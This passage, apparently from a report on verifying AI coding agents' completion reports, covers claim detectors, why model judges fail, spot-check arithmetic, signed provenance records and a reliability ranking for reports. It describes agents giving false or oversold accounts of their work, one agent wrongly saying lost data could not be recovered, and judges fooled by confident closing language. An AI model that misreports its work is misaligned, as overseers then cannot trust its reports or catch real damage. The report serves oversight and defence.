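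FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is 9.71 to 15.49). Its measured recall may be too high, however, because it covers only the claims the researchers labelled, and they warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. They have not tested it on companies' private code. Some of its alarms are also pedantic. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

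FaithDetector would probably have flagged the claim about callers, because the transcript showed a search of only one folder. It would have accepted the claim that all tests passed.

Advani had found that model judges did little better than guessing at a similar job. He asked five models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. He tried five prompts and also gave some judges the full task specification, but the best score was 0.64. The judges treated confident closing language as a sign of completion, and the best score came from a judge that did not see the closing message.

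A judge needs access to the records, because the report alone gives it little to go on except how it is written. But most of Advani's judges had the whole conversation, including the tool results, and still did badly. It probably helps to make the model find a record for every claim, as FaithDetector does, rather than ask whether the whole task succeeded. Newer models may also explain much of the difference in results. Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of unfaithful claims with only the simple prompt. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them whether the method or the model mattered more.

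Advani got better results from a much cheaper program that learned which words and phrases tend to appear in false successes. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's alarms were false, and it did much worse when he trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse. He recommends using such programs to choose what people review, and checking the system's state directly where mistakes have serious consequences.

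A reviewing model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In an experiment in Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), all 122 verdicts on check results were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported the facts and another 11 included conclusions the model had no authority to draw. Anyone who relies on a model's review should open some of the records it cites. Pang and colleagues add that a reviewer with the same context and assumptions as the agent may just repeat the agent's conclusion, so the company should at least give the reviewing model the original task and the records.

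### How many unfaithful reports get through

If 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, a manager with 50 unread reports can expect about 18 or 19 of them to contain one (50 × 0.37 = 18.5), though chance could easily make the number anything from 12 to 25.

A person who checks ten of the 50 reports at random, and makes no mistakes, will find 3.7 faulty reports on average and leave 14.8 unread. Spot-checking is a good way to learn that the company has a problem, but a poor way to remove it or to find rare, serious cases. If 1.8% of sessions contain severe overselling, as in Transluce's SWE-chat data, a sample of ten has an 83% chance of containing none. The company would have to check about 165 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

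FaithDetector could check all 50 reports. It misses 13% of unfaithful claims, but one alarm is enough to make somebody read the report, and most of the unfaithful reports in the sample contained two or more such claims. If its misses are independent of one another, it has a 13% chance of raising no alarm on a report with one unfaithful claim, 1.7% with two and 0.2% with three. Given the number of unfaithful claims per report in the sample, it would miss about 5.5% of the unfaithful reports, or about one of the 18.5, compared with about 2.4 if each contained only one unfaithful claim.

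FaithDetector would miss more individual claims than whole reports. At the published rates, 50 reports would contain about 59 unfaithful claims, and FaithDetector would miss about eight of them, mostly in reports it had flagged for another reason. It would also raise about five false alarms.

These figures assume that the company's reports resemble the ones in the sample, that the detector works equally well on them, and that whoever receives a correct alarm confirms the problem. They also assume that the detector's misses are independent, which is the least safe assumption, because a detector that analyzes a codebase incorrectly may miss every false claim about it. In that case, the number of unfaithful reports without an alarm would be closer to 2.4 than to one.

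People probably help most by reading the flagged reports in full and checking a few random unflagged ones, because those show what the detector misses at this company. A person can also raise questions whose answers aren't in the records, such as why a blank key should count as a match.

### What a signed record proves

All these checks depend on records that somebody may need months later. In-toto is a framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software and digitally signing each record. SLSA, a related standard, uses the same format to record how a finished program was built. A valid signature means that the holder of a particular key signed the record and nobody has changed it since.

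According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact, or that what it includes is true. A signed completion report can therefore still be false. For the merge script, signed records could have proved that the program running each night came from the approved commit. That would help if someone suspected tampering, but the retailer's problem was in the approved commit itself.

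Kainan and Hershman's format, agentic process evidence, would link the code to the agent's work. When someone makes a commit, the system collects the logs of every agent session that affected it and computes a digest of each log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log. It then signs a statement that ties these digests to the commit and names the models, the owner and any reviewers. A check outside the agent blocks the change if the statement is missing or a log doesn't match its digest. The data team could have used this record to trace the script back to the agent's session half a year later. But the signature can't stop someone from deleting the logs, and the statement would omit any session the system didn't capture. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but don't report any use of it.

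In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026), who work at the software company AlphaBitCore, propose a system meant to prove that an agent did only what it had permission to do. A "contract" sets out the permitted actions and how long the permission lasts. A gateway allows or refuses each action, and only one component holds the credentials to change anything. That component must log each change before making it, so an agent can't make an unlogged change unless the credentials leak. The system also saves the inputs so an auditor can replay the work, and it issues a certificate if all the checks pass.

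Rhodes and Kang's prototype ran on one machine and added about 2.7 milliseconds to each task. It rejected every altered log and every action that had bypassed the gateway, as the design guarantees if nobody forges a signature. They acknowledge that the certificate doesn't show whether the contract was sensible. If the retailer had run the merge script through such a system under a contract that let it delete any duplicate, the script could have deleted the 2,999 valid customers and still received a valid certificate. A contract that capped deletions at 50 a night would have stopped it.

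None of these records shows that a person understood the change. Farrag and Saber note that in-toto and SLSA can show that a step ran and who ran it, but not that anyone reviewed the code. Agentic process evidence has a field for reviewers, but the field holds only names. In Kainan and Hershman's example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person.

### How far to rely on a report

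How much checking a report needs depends on what will happen if it is wrong. Suppose a check takes half an hour of an engineer's time, which costs $50. If a claim has a one-in-five chance of being wrong and the mistake would cost $100 to undo, the expected loss is $20, so the check isn't worth it. If the mistake could cost $200,000, the check pays for itself even if it lowers the chance of that loss by only 1 in 4,000.

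The ranking below starts with the most reliable reports. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Report | What a company can reasonably do on the strength of it |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the agent has confirmed the important claims against the state of the system, and hidden tests passed on the exact version | Take an action that is hard to undo, if a person with authority also approves it |
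| Hidden tests passed on the exact version, but nobody has looked at the live system | Release a change that the company can reverse quickly |
| The agent admits that it failed or left work unfinished | Decide what to finish or check next |
| Every claim links to a record, and a second model found no problem | Use the work in a draft, a trial on copied data or a minor internal tool |
| The agent makes specific claims without evidence, such as which files it changed | Decide where to start checking |
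| The agent makes sweeping claims without evidence, such as that everything works | Nothing, except note that the agent has stopped |

An admission of failure ranks above a well-documented claim of success because Wang and colleagues found no admissions that were contradicted, and because believing a mistaken admission usually leads only to some extra work. The harm can be greater if the agent also says that lost data can't be recovered, as Replit's agent wrongly did, so the user should try to recover it anyway.

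Making an action easier to undo often takes less work than making the report more reliable. The retailer's script could have hidden duplicate records for 30 days before deleting them. Staff noticed the missing customers the next morning, so they could have restored all 2,999 that day.
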